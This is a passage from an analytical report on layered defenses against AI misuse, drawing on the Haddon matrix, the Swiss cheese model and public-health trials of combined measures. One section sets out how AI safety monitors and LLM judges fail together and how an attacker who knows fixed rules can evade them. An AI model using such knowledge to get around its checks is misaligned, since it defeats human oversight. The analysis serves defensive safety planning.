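The table supports about half of what one might expect given that developers write most of the technical papers on misuse. One might expect most effort to go into the model before any harm occurs, with little for victims and little after the event.

The pre-event agent cell has the widest range of measures and by far the most testing. None of the nine entries in the host column has evidence of a benefit, and the two that researchers have tested, cloned-voice recognition and phishing training, proved weak.

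The post-event row is better than expected. It has a measure for every harm in every column, although eight of the twelve entries are untested. It also has probably the best evidence in the matrix, a study of Britain's refund rule based on actual losses across the country. Most tests of classifiers measure whether a model gives a harmful answer, and inferring fewer victims from fewer harmful answers requires several further assumptions.

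The count may partly reflect who writes papers, since a developer has the staff and the motive to publish tests of its classifiers and a school counselor usually has neither. It also depends on the definition of the event, which puts most of what developers do in the pre-event row.

Spending would measure effort better than the number of measures does, but developers do not seem to publish what they spend on safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists some of the money for society's own defenses, including a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy and other causes, and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for several causes, and the share for these defenses is unclear. The report describes the known sums as small compared with total investment in AI. Private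 investment in generative AI alone was $33.9 billion in 2024. However, the hypothesis is about how these sums compare with spending on model safeguards, which total investment does not show.

### Societal resilience in the International AI Safety Report

The figures come from a chapter on societal resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harms from AI. They sort measures by these four functions, which roughly match the phases of the matrix.

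| Function | Closest phase | Example for cyberattacks | Example for synthetic media and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Pre-event | Multi-factor login | Media literacy |
| Absorb | Event | Dividing networks, automatic shutdown | Detecting and labeling synthetic content |
| Recover | Post-event | Restoring data from offline backups | Telling the public that content is synthetic |
| Adapt | Post-event, and pre-event for the next shock | Incident reporting | Legal liability |

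"Adapt" is a useful addition because Haddon's rows end with the victim's recovery, so a planner using them has to remember that a response to one event can prevent the next. The two schemes also classify media literacy differently. Bengio and colleagues put it under "resist", but under Runyan's rule it is an event measure because it takes effect when someone encounters a fake.

The chapter's conclusion about the evidence is much the same as the one from the table of three harms. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They say some measures are fairly mature, such as cyberattack response procedures, while others are still at an early stage, such as software that detects AI-generated content. Every box in their own table has an entry, but they explain that the examples come from earlier risks that did not involve AI.

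The chapter's examples for synthetic media mostly address deception by teaching people about fakes, detecting them, labeling them and correcting the record. These measures may help voters or a company's customers, but they do little for someone in a sexual deepfake whose classmates already know it is fake. The chapter leaves out counseling, image removal and refunds for fraud victims. This gap is hard to see because the chapter has no columns for what a measure acts on, such as a host column, which would have raised the question of what each victim needs.

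Bengio and colleagues convincingly explain why some cells still have few safeguards. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company gains enough to pay for it, and AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models contribute to. The British refund rule changed this for fraud by making payment firms share the losses.

### Whether to fill an empty cell

An empty cell is worth investigating, but it does not by itself justify spending money. Haddon wanted planners to set priorities by what measures cost and how much they reduce the total damage, and a set of measures that fills every cell could be expensive and still reduce the damage very little.

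Some empty cells don't need filling because a measure in another cell already prevents the harm. Nobody can switch off a cloned voice in the middle of a call, but a bank can prevent the loss by holding the payment. Influenza planners similarly could do little about the virus, so they worked on the other three columns instead.

Other cells should probably stay empty because filling them would burden the wrong person. For sexual deepfakes, the event host cell would contain measures that make the pupil more resistant to harm while the image is spreading, such as lessons in not being upset by it. Even if such lessons worked, stopping the classmate and removing the image would be fairer.

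A safeguard that fills an empty cell can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe Big Sleep, Google's autonomous AI system for finding unknown software flaws, which reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but they warn that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers.

The most promising candidates may be little-used measures that support something that already works. In Britain, for example, many scam victims have not claimed refunds. Telling them about the refund scheme would cost little, and most of those with eligible claims would get their money back. This would probably do more good than inventing a measure for the event agent cell.

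Barnett and colleagues suggest choosing the measures with the greatest feasibility or influence for each of the twelve cells. This works well for drawing up a shortlist, but dividing a budget this way could be wasteful, because the best measure in one cell may be worse than the third best in another. A planner therefore needs a way to compare measures across cells.

### Comparing a tool ban with a removal duty

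Runyan added a third dimension to the matrix for this purpose, made up of seven criteria for judging any measure:

- **Effectiveness:** how well the measure works when people apply it.
- **Cost:** what it costs, who pays, and what it would cost to do nothing.
- **Freedom:** whose liberty it restricts.
- **Equity:** whether it treats everyone alike, or gives more help to those at greater risk.
- **Stigmatization:** whether it marks people out in a harmful way.
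- **Preferences:** whether the people affected want it.
- **Feasibility:** whether it is technically and politically possible, and whether someone has the resources to do it.

Runyan advised planners to decide how much each criterion matters before they list any measures, and to leave feasibility until last, since good ideas may otherwise never get a hearing. Planners can then compare measures in words or with numbers. With numbers, they multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add up the results:

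total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weight₇ × score₇)

This example compares two laws against sexual deepfakes. A ban on nudify tools, such as Minnesota's, is a pre-event measure, while the federal removal duty is an event measure. The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and are only illustrative.

| Criterion | Ban on nudify tools | 48-hour removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 3: can prevent images, but not those from open-weight models | 2: starts only after the victim finds the image |
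| Cost | 4: authorities pursue a few makers instead of many users | 3: every platform has to handle requests |
| Freedom | 2: may also prohibit lawful images | 3: platforms in a hurry may remove lawful images |
| Equity | 5: also protects people who would never learn of the image | 2: helps only those able to find and report it |
| Stigmatization | 5: no victim has to come forward | 3: victims have to identify themselves to the platform |
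| Preferences | 3: no survey seems to compare the two | 3: no survey seems to compare the two |
| Feasibility | 2: faces a lawsuit | 4: already in force |
| Total with equal weights | 24 | 20 |

The ban scores low on freedom and feasibility because of events in Minnesota, where Grok's developer, xAI, has sued to block the state's law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks people should shun nudify apps and those who use them, but agrees that the law is probably unconstitutional and considers it far too broad. This is one commentator's opinion, and a court may disagree.

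With equal weights, the ban scores four points higher than the removal duty. If freedom and feasibility count double, the ban leads by only 28 to 27, and if they count triple, the removal duty leads by 34 to 32. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore choose different laws because they weight the criteria differently.

Better drafting could matter more than the choice of weights. If a legislature limited the ban to apps built for undressing people, the ban's score for freedom might rise to 4 and its score for feasibility to 3, but its score for effectiveness might fall to 2 because it would not cover general-purpose generators such as Grok. The ban's total would then be 26 with equal weights and 40 with the triple weights, higher than the removal duty's total in both cases.

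A lead of one or two points means little when each score could easily be off by one. Adding scores also lets a measure's low cost offset its unfairness, so a planner might reject any measure that scores below a minimum on freedom or equity. Scoring is mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

A legislature can also pass both laws, since the removal duty does not prohibit the tools themselves. When the FTC warned 12 companies with nudify tools, it objected that they gave victims no way to request removal.

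### What the grid hides

Researchers who study complex systems doubt that a safeguard works the same way whatever else happens, which scoring each one separately assumes. In *Integrating complex systems science into road safety research and practice, Part 1*, Naumann, Kuhlberg and colleagues (2020) consider the Haddon matrix useful for listing causes and measures, but argue that it and similar frameworks cannot show how the parts of a problem affect one another over time. Effects may be delayed or out of proportion to their causes, and people adapt.

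Some safety measures have had unwelcome effects. Antilock brakes can encourage riskier driving, and people who have a designated driver may drink more. Protecting one group can also endanger another, since some vehicles that are safer for their occupants are more dangerous to pedestrians. Between 2007 and 2017, the overall death rate on US roads fell by about 15 percent, but the rate for pedestrians rose by 18 percent. A planner whose matrix had only drivers and passengers in the host column would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in pedestrian deaths.

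Naumann and colleagues emphasize feedback loops, in which a change sets off effects that in turn strengthen or weaken it. Britain's refund rule seems to have created a loop that weakens fraud. When fraud rises, payment firms have to refund more, so they have more reason to hold suspicious payments, and fraud falls. But stricter holds may push fraudsters towards payments that the rule does not cover. The matrix puts the refund rule and the payment holds in separate cells, and it does not show fraudsters moving to other payments.

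Haddon had partly anticipated this criticism forty years earlier, when he suggested drawing arrows between cells. His example was how a worker's body and the machine interact during the event. In the British case, an arrow from the refund rule to payment holds would show the connection.

Arrows address only part of the criticism, because a plain arrow does not show whether one measure strengthens or weakens another, by how much, or how soon. Planners can add plus and minus signs and mark the delays, but the drawing then becomes much like the causal loop diagrams that Naumann and colleagues recommend. Twelve cells also allow 132 arrows (one in each direction between every pair), so the drawing soon becomes crowded, and someone still has to decide which arrows matter.

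Some important connections may lie outside the problem the planner set out to study. Bengio and colleagues give an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. A payment hold can fail similarly if the fraud team that should call the customer does not work at weekends.

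The grid can also lead planners to focus too much on the short term. *A life course approach to injury prevention* points out that people usually apply the pre-event phase to the period shortly before an injury, although some causes go back years or even a generation. For sexual deepfakes, a planner might list app stores and model refusals but overlook how a teenager comes to think of such an image as a joke. Masnick observes that norms against these tools take time to form, so a study lasting only a few months would probably miss the change.

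The matrix is still worth using. *From monocausality to systems thinking* presents systems methods as a supplement to older ones and acknowledged in 2015 that no systems model could yet be both numerically precise and realistic. There is even less data for modeling misuse. A planner could start with the matrix and then draw feedback loops only for measures likely to change how misusers or companies behave, which would include the refund rule but probably not offline backups.

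## How the effects of several layers add up

A new safeguard may add much less protection than its own test results suggest, because it adds almost nothing if it fails in the same cases as the safeguards already in place. Even a mediocre safeguard can help a great deal if it fails in different cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

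### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who developed it over about ten years (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). In *Human error* (2000), Reason compared the defenses of hospitals and other complex systems to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, and its holes are weaknesses that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the danger. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

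Some holes come from mistakes by the people doing the work and soon close. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which can last for years. A latent condition can also open holes in several slices at once. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, from a US agency for patient safety, gives an example from surgery. A hurried technologist mislabels an x-ray, a hurried surgeon does not notice, and the staff rush through marking the correct part of the body. Haste weakens all three protections, even though they look separate.

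In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues use the Swiss cheese picture to explain defense in depth, an engineering term for using several protections so that safety does not depend on any one of them. They describe it as "layers of independent safeguards" and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. Some of their layers are outside the model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. The benefit of layering depends heavily on whether the safeguards really are independent.

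People also disagree about what counts as a layer. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly in healthcare quality work, who said they knew the model well. Only 14 recognized that a procedure for limiting the consequences of an error could be a slice. Someone who excluded such procedures when mapping defenses against AI misuse would leave out the whole post-event row. Perneger suggested combining Reason's Swiss cheese model with Haddon's matrix, and noted that Reason's model emphasizes chance rather than deliberate action.

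### When layers fail together

Suppose three safeguards each stop 80 percent of harmful attempts and are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the others fail. The share of attempts that gets past all three is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that one attempt in ten defeats all three safeguards for a shared reason, perhaps because they all work poorly in the same language. Each safeguard still stops 80 percent of attempts overall, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. Each must therefore let through about 11 percent of the other attempts. If those failures are independent, about 10.1 percent of all attempts get through (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³).

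| Number of layers, each stopping 80 percent | Share getting through if independent | Share getting through with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

Adding more layers with this weakness cannot bring the last column below 10 percent. But a fourth layer that stopped only half of all attempts, including half of those that exploit the weakness, would cut the share to about 5 percent. A planner should therefore sometimes choose a weaker safeguard over a stronger one that resembles the existing layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more extreme example. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

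A 0.8 percent chance of success per attempt can still be too high when a misuser can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. This probability matters most if a single success could be catastrophic. For fabricated images, where every success hurts someone, the expected number of successes is more informative. It is 0.8 in 100 attempts, compared with 20 with only one layer, so the extra layers prevent most of the harm.

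Limiting the number of attempts helps in both cases. If a provider closes the account after ten attempts and the misuser can't open another, the chance of at least one success falls from 55 to about 8 percent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. A misuser gains nothing by repeating a request that a filter always blocks, but one who has found a shared weakness can use it again.

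False alarms add up too. If three independent layers each block 5 percent of harmless requests, together they block about 14 percent.

### Measures in different phases

Layers do not all have to stop the same thing. The expected loss from a kind of misuse is a product of four factors:

expected loss = attempts × share reaching the victim × damage per case × share not repaired

The first two factors belong to the pre-event phase, the third to the event phase and the fourth to the post-event phase. In this invented example of payment fraud, each factor has its own measure or group of measures, which reduces it by 30 percent. Penalties deter some fraudsters, providers' checks stop some of the rest, payment holds limit the damage, and banks recover some of the money.

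| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 700 |
| Share reaching the victim | 10% | 7% |
| Damage per case | £5,000 | £3,500 |
| Share not repaired | 100% | 70% |
| Expected loss | £500,000 | £120,050 |

Each of the four measures alone would have prevented 30 percent of the loss, saving £150,000. Together they prevent about 76 percent, because 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, of the loss remains. Adding up the savings from four separate evaluations would give £600,000, which is more than the £500,000 the fraudsters took.

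Placing defenses in different phases also helps when defenses of the same kind share a weakness. If 10 percent of attempts to clone a voice get past every filter on a model, another filter of the same kind will not stop them. A payment hold that halves fraud losses will still do so for those attempts, because it works no matter how the fraudster obtained the cloned voice.

The multiplication is exact only if planners measure each factor among the cases that remain after the earlier measures. Providers' checks may mainly stop amateurs, leaving the more skilled fraudsters, who take more from each victim. If the remaining cases averaged £7,000 in damage before any payments were held, the final loss would be about £168,000 instead of £120,000, still a reduction of two-thirds. Planners also have to decide whose loss to count, because a refund moves the victim's loss to a payment firm, while recovering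 the money reduces the total loss.

### Seat belts and air bags

Road safety researchers face the same problem when a country introduces several measures at once. In 2009, one of them, Rune Elvik, compared two ways of estimating the combined effect. The first assumes that each measure keeps its full percentage effect when combined with others, so the shares of accidents left by each measure are multiplied. If two measures prevent 30 and 20 percent of accidents, 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, would remain. The second assumes that the most effective measure weakens the others. If the weaker measure prevented only 10 percent of the remaining accidents, for instance, 63 percent would be left.

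Elvik found only a few studies that had evaluated several measures at the same places, and their results were consistent with both models. A study of a road safety program in Victoria, Australia, between 1990 and 1996 suggested that measures weaken one another's effects. In a later paper, Elvik still called the interactions "poorly understood".

There is more evidence on seat belts and air bags, because researchers can compare deaths with each device alone and with both. *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags* (Glassbrenner and Starnes, 2009) explains how NHTSA does this. Of 100 car drivers who would die with neither device, a lap and shoulder belt alone saves 48, and a frontal air bag alone saves 14. For belted drivers, an air bag prevents 11 percent of the remaining deaths, or about 6 of 52, so the two devices together save 54. If the air bag were as effective for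 belted drivers as for unbelted ones, the total would be 55, so the effects of the two devices overlap very little.

Another NHTSA comparison shows no overlap. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that belts reduce deaths among drivers and front passengers by 45 percent in cars without air bags and by 48 percent in cars with two. But each estimate has a sampling error of at least four percentage points, so the data are too imprecise to rule out a small overlap.

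After states began to require belts, some survivors seem to have falsely claimed that they had been wearing one, and the apparent effect of belts jumped to over 60 percent. NHTSA had to adjust later data for this exaggeration, so the figures also depend on that correction.

HealthDay's *Seatbelts, Airbags Cut Car Crash Death Risk 50-70 Percent* describes a study that found a larger effect for air bags but a similar pattern. The odds of death were 52 percent lower with a seat belt, 32 percent lower with an air bag and 67 percent lower with both. Multiplying the remaining odds, 0.48 × 0.68, gives 0.33, almost exactly what the study found for the two together.

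Seat belts and frontal air bags work well together, but both have a weakness in side impacts. Belts prevent 74 percent of deaths in rollovers but only 10 percent when another vehicle or object hits the occupant's own side of the car, and frontal air bags are not designed for that kind of crash. Carmakers needed something that worked differently, so they added side air bags.

### Which AI safeguards fail together

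Some collections of AI safeguards contain fewer layers than they seem to. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a model to a donut, a single slice with a large hole. Training the model to refuse harmful requests makes the hole smaller but does not add a slice. The paper also warns against using the same model to guard itself, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the guard. Separate programs can also fail together, and *SAGE* (2026) lists shared training data, underlying models, definitions of forbidden content and infrastructure as reasons.

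*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested programs that decide whether an autonomous AI system may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the programs should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, compared with about 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent. A set of fixed rules that checks the text for suspicious patterns missed 13.4 percent by itself, more than either judge. But the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

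Yang converts these results into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(share that all layers miss) ÷ ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average is the geometric mean. For the two judges, the formula gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Across all pairs of judges, the result ranged from 1.2 to 1.6 layers, depending partly on how Yang counted actions that a judge had referred to a human. For a judge combined with the rules, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.1 layers.

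Improving one layer did not always improve the combined defense. An extra set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by 20 percent, but the judges were already catching every additional action it caught. A crude blocklist missed 86 percent of the actions by itself but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

Fixed rules may lose their advantage outside such a test, because nobody in Yang's study was trying to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53 percent of a set of unfamiliar cases. Using judges from different companies may not help either, since a judge from another vendor showed much the same overlap. Yang estimates that between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap arises because some cases are hard for every judge.

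Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did test safeguards against attackers who adapted to them. They put seven safeguards around small open-weight models. Whenever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the complete system than estimated from testing each safeguard separately. The system also refused more harmless requests than estimated, 83 percent instead of 60 percent. As in Yang's study, much of the overlap in which attacks the safeguards miss seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. The models were old and weak, so the exact numbers probably do not apply to current commercial systems.

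*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar evidence from a software study in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as expected if the programs had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If this also applies to classifiers, layers made of AI models could become less independent even as each one improves.

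Anthropic used the same constitution to train its request and answer classifiers, so both might miss a danger that the constitution leaves out. In the company's 2025 test, the answer classifier caught three-quarters of the attacks that the other safeguards had missed. That is strong evidence that the answer classifier was worth having, but it does not show whether the two classifiers are independent, because that would require knowing how well the answer classifier does alone.

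Safeguards built into an open-weight model share a weakness even when they work differently, because the misuser controls the model file. This is true of data filtering and circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined.

Safeguards from different cells of the matrix should share fewer weaknesses. For example, a supplier that screens DNA orders does not rely on the classifier that a misuser has evaded. But safeguards in different cells can still fail together, and no study seems to have measured how often they do. In a voice-clone fraud, a call-back rule belongs to the social environment and a payment hold to the technical environment. An employee who fully believes the caller may skip the call-back and then assure the bank that the payment is genuine, so one deception defeats both safeguards. Requiring approval from a second employee who has never spoken to the fraudster would remove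 that shared weakness.

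## What trials of combined interventions found

Public health researchers have tested packages of measures against falls, household injuries, overdoses, suicide and drunk driving. The packages generally had smaller effects than would be expected if each measure reduced risk independently. They often did little better than their best component, and several of the largest trials found no clear benefit. In some trials, only a minority of the intended recipients got the component most likely to help them.

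### Testing measures separately and together

To test how well a call-back rule and a payment hold work together against payment fraud, researchers could randomly divide many similar companies into four equal groups, which get neither measure, only the call-back rule, only the hold, or both. This design is called a factorial trial. The table gives invented results, with losses in the group with neither measure set at 100.

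| | No payment hold | Payment hold |
|---|---|---|
| No call-back rule | 100 | 60 |
| Call-back rule | 70 | 55 |

Alone, the rule prevents 30 percent of losses and the hold prevents 40 percent. If each kept its full percentage effect alongside the other, losses with both would be 100 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 42. They are 55, so the two measures overlap. Researchers can express the overlap as an interaction ratio, which compares the effect of the rule with and without the hold:

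interaction ratio = (55 ÷ 60) ÷ (70 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.31

A ratio of 1 means that neither measure changes the other's percentage effect. Above 1, two protective measures weaken each other, and below 1 they strengthen each other.

A trial of the whole package would compare only the groups with losses of 100 and 55. It would show that the package prevents 45 percent of losses, but not that the hold alone prevents 40 percent, or that a company with a hold would cut its remaining losses by only 8 percent if it added the rule. Most trials of combined public health measures have this design.

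The number of groups in a factorial trial doubles with every added measure, so three measures need eight groups, and one measure from each of the matrix's twelve cells would need 4,096. Interactions are also hard to detect, because measuring an interaction as precisely as the effect of one measure takes about four times as many participants. For example, the overall effect of the call-back rule is the average of two comparisons, one among companies with a hold and one among companies without, and the interaction is the difference between those comparisons. If each comparison has a variance of v, their average has a variance of v/2 and their difference has a variance of 2v, which is four times as large.

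### Exercise, eyesight and hazards at home

*Randomised factorial trial of falls prevention among older people* (Day, Fildes and colleagues, 2002) tested three measures on 1,090 people aged 70 or over living at home in Melbourne. The measures were a weekly exercise class for 15 weeks with daily exercises at home, removing hazards from the home, for example by fitting handrails, and referring people with poor eyesight for treatment. The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups, one for each combination of measures. Participants recorded their falls on a calendar for 18 months.

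Exercise reduced the rate of first falls by 18 percent, a rate ratio of 0.82. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 0.70 to 0.97. The intervals for the other two measures included 1, the ratio for no effect, so neither had a statistically significant effect by itself. For all three together, Day and colleagues estimated a rate ratio of 0.67, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.88.

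The 0.67 comes from a statistical model in which the effects multiply, not directly from the people who received all three measures, so it doesn't prove that weak measures can add up to a strong package. The published figures imply ratios of about 0.89 for eyesight and 0.92 for hazards, and 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.92 is 0.67. The researchers chose this model after testing for interactions and finding none that came close to significance.

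Those tests are only weak evidence that the measures work independently. The trial had enough people to detect a 25 percent reduction in falls from one measure, but detecting an interaction of the same size would have required about four times as many. Judging from the interval for exercise, an estimated interaction ratio of 1 would have had an interval from about 0.72 to 1.39. At 1.39, exercise would prevent about 30 percent of first falls among people whose homes stayed the same, but only 3 percent among people whose homes had been made safer. The trial is therefore consistent with both full independence and almost complete overlap.

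The participants also knew which measures they had received. People who had attended the exercise classes may have been more reluctant to report a fall, which would make exercise look more effective than it was.

### What 110 trials of fall programs add

Most fall prevention programs have been tested only as packages of measures. A review for the research network Cochrane, *Multifactorial and multiple component interventions for preventing falls in older people* (Swarnalatha, Wood and colleagues, 2026), combined 110 randomized trials with 48,919 people aged 60 or over. It distinguishes tailored programs, which match the measures to each person's risks, from uniform programs, which give everyone the same measures.

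| Program | Compared with | Ratio of fall rates (95% interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | Usual care | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.87) | 29 |
| Tailored | Advice or education | 1.09 (1.00 to 1.18) | 7 |
| Uniform | Usual care | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.04) | 14 |
| Uniform | Exercise | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.04) | 8 |
| Uniform | Advice or education | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08) | 7 |

The comparison with exercise gives the best indication of what the other components add, which is somewhere between nothing and a modest gain. In the ten trials that also counted how many people fell at least once, the uniform packages had almost the same result as exercise, with a ratio of 0.97 (0.90 to 1.05). This fits Day's finding that exercise accounted for most of the benefit. An earlier overview, *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Prevent Falls in Older People*, likewise noted that few uniform packages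 had worked and that those that did included exercise.

Tailored programs reduced falls by about a quarter compared with usual care, but they did no better than simple advice, and perhaps slightly worse. Swarnalatha and colleagues are more confident in the comparison with advice. The results of the 29 trials against usual care varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of what any particular program would achieve.

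The case for uniform packages has weakened as evidence has accumulated. The 2018 version of the review found that these packages reduced falls by 26 percent compared with usual care (ratio 0.74, 0.60 to 0.91), according to Cochrane's *Do multifactorial approaches (those tailored to a person’s individual risk factors)*. That estimate came from six trials with 1,085 people, while the 2026 estimate of 9 percent comes from 14 trials with 4,026 people. The estimate for tailored programs hardly changed over the same period.

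The new review's results show that uniform packages may reduce the number of people who fall at least once, with a ratio of 0.88 (0.80 to 0.97) against usual care, but its conclusions describe the same effect as little or none. The interval supports the more favorable description because it lies entirely below 1.

### Two large trials in ordinary clinics

In 2020, two much larger trials tested fall programs in ordinary healthcare, and neither significantly reduced the injuries it set out to prevent. *A Randomized Trial of a Multifactorial Strategy to Prevent Serious Fall Injuries* (Bhasin, Gill and Reuben, 2020) reports on STRIDE, an American trial in 86 medical practices with 5,451 people aged 70 or over who had an increased risk of injury from a fall. In half of the practices, trained nurses checked each patient for seven risk factors, such as poor balance, certain medicines and hazards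 at home, and agreed on a plan with the patient. Patients in the other practices got a leaflet, and their doctors received the results of a short screening.

The rate of first serious injuries was 8 percent lower with the program, a ratio of 0.92 (0.80 to 1.06). For first injuries reported by patients, including minor ones, the ratio was 0.90, with a 99 percent interval from 0.83 to 0.99. The program probably did some good, but the reduction in serious injuries was much smaller than the 20 percent the researchers had hoped for.

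*Screening and Intervention to Prevent Falls and Fractures in Older People* (Lamb, Bruce and Hossain, 2020) reports the English trial, PreFIT, which had 9,803 participants aged 70 or over from 63 practices. Everyone received an advice booklet by mail. A third of the practices did nothing more. The others also sent a questionnaire and offered people at higher risk either an exercise program or a tailored program. Compared with the booklet alone, the ratio of fracture rates was 1.20 (0.91 to 1.59) in the exercise group and 1.30 (0.99 to 1.71) in the tailored group. Both estimates point towards more fractures, though chance could explain this.

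Few people in PreFIT actually exercised. Of the 3,279 people in the exercise group, 697, or 21 percent, accepted the offer. Most of the others were not at higher risk, but about a third of those invited declined. Earlier trials of the same exercises had reduced falls by 35 percent, according to PEDro, a database of physiotherapy research. The effect that low uptake should leave can be estimated:

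reduction in the whole group = share of falls among people reached × reduction among those people

People at higher risk fell about 1.8 times as often as the average participant, so the 21 percent who accepted would account for about 38 percent of all falls. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.35 gives a reduction of 13 percent, or a ratio of 0.87. Half of the participants waited more than 14 weeks to start, which raises the expected ratio to about 0.89. Lamb and colleagues found a ratio of 0.99 (0.86 to 1.14). Poor delivery could therefore have hidden the effect of a program as good as the earlier trials suggested, but the result fits better with a less effective program.

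PEDro suggests the difference may come from how therapists taught the exercises, since the original program used four or five home visits. The number of sessions is unlikely to explain it, because PreFIT participants attended an average of 5.5.

*Sustainable fall prevention across Europe* warns that health services may read the two trials as proof that fall prevention does not work. It argues that the trials show how hard it is to deliver proven measures within current health systems. This distinction is useful to researchers, who can try to improve delivery, but someone choosing a package now gains little from a measure that ordinary clinics can't deliver well.

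Ordinary clinics have sometimes done better. In *A Multicomponent Primary-Care Intervention for Preventing Falls in Older Adults*, 117 family doctors randomly assigned 1,757 patients to nutritional advice alone or to a package that also included medical counseling, exercise and a home check. Patients who got the package had 26 percent fewer falls, but their odds of a fracture were 2.39 times as high, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. About 30 percent of patients did not complete the study, which could have distorted both results. Still, counting only falls would have made the package look like a success. Tests of AI safeguards can mislead in a similar way when they count harmful answers rather than victims.

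### Free equipment for homes with young children

Programs to prevent injuries to young children at home usually start with education. Some add free or cheap equipment, such as smoke alarms and stair gates, and some also install it or inspect the home. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* lists seven levels of support, from usual care to all four components combined.

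No single trial has compared all of these packages, so researchers use network meta-analysis, which links trials through the packages they have in common. For example, one trial might compare education plus equipment with education alone, and another might compare education alone with usual care. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives an estimate for education plus equipment against usual care. This works only if the trials studied similar families. Otherwise, a difference between families could look like a difference between packages.

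*The Effectiveness of Different Interventions to Promote Poison Prevention Behaviours in Households* used this method and found that more intensive packages did better than education alone for every safety practice it examined. The best package varied by practice. Education and equipment were important for all of them, while inspections mattered more for storing household chemicals safely and for keeping the poison center's phone number at hand. A package with many components can therefore include some that do nothing for a given practice.

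These results concern what parents do, and it is uncertain how many injuries the changes prevent. *Health outcomes related to the provision of free, tangible goods* reviewed six studies that gave people free safety equipment, including stair gates, mouth guards and hip protectors, and recorded their injuries. Eight of the 23 results were statistically significant, and in all eight, the people who had not received the equipment did better. The explanation given in the studies is that people seldom used the equipment. Low use could explain a lack of benefit, but not a worse outcome. The eight results also came from only three studies, so they are not fully independent.

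The fullest package may not be the best value either. According to *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for increasing the possession of functioning smoke alarms*, education plus free or cheap alarms was more cost-effective than packages that also included fitting or inspection. The education and alarm package cost about £34,000 for each extra year of healthy life if households had one young child, but £4,500 if they had 1.8 on average. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the assumed number of children, it is more useful for comparing packages than for deciding whether to pay for any of them.

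### Overdose deaths in 67 communities

The HEALing Communities Study tested a much more ambitious package to reduce deaths from opioids, a group of drugs that includes heroin and fentanyl. It covered 67 counties, cities and towns in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, with about 8.2 million adults. Researchers randomly chose 34 communities to start the program in January 2020, and the other 33 waited until July 2022, as *Increasing access* describes. Before the study, the two groups had similar rates of opioid overdose deaths, about 40 a year per 100,000 adults.

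The program had three parts, according to *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*. Local coalitions chose measures suited to their area, the study gave them a list of measures with good evidence behind them, and publicity campaigns tried to reduce stigma and encourage people to seek treatment. *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* explains that each community had to choose at least one measure of each of five types:

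- handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose, and teaching people to use it
- offering more treatment with medication such as methadone
- connecting people to that treatment
- helping them stay in it
- prescribing opioids more safely

Safer prescribing and treatment act before an overdose, and naloxone acts during one. In theory, a combination that covers both phases should work well.

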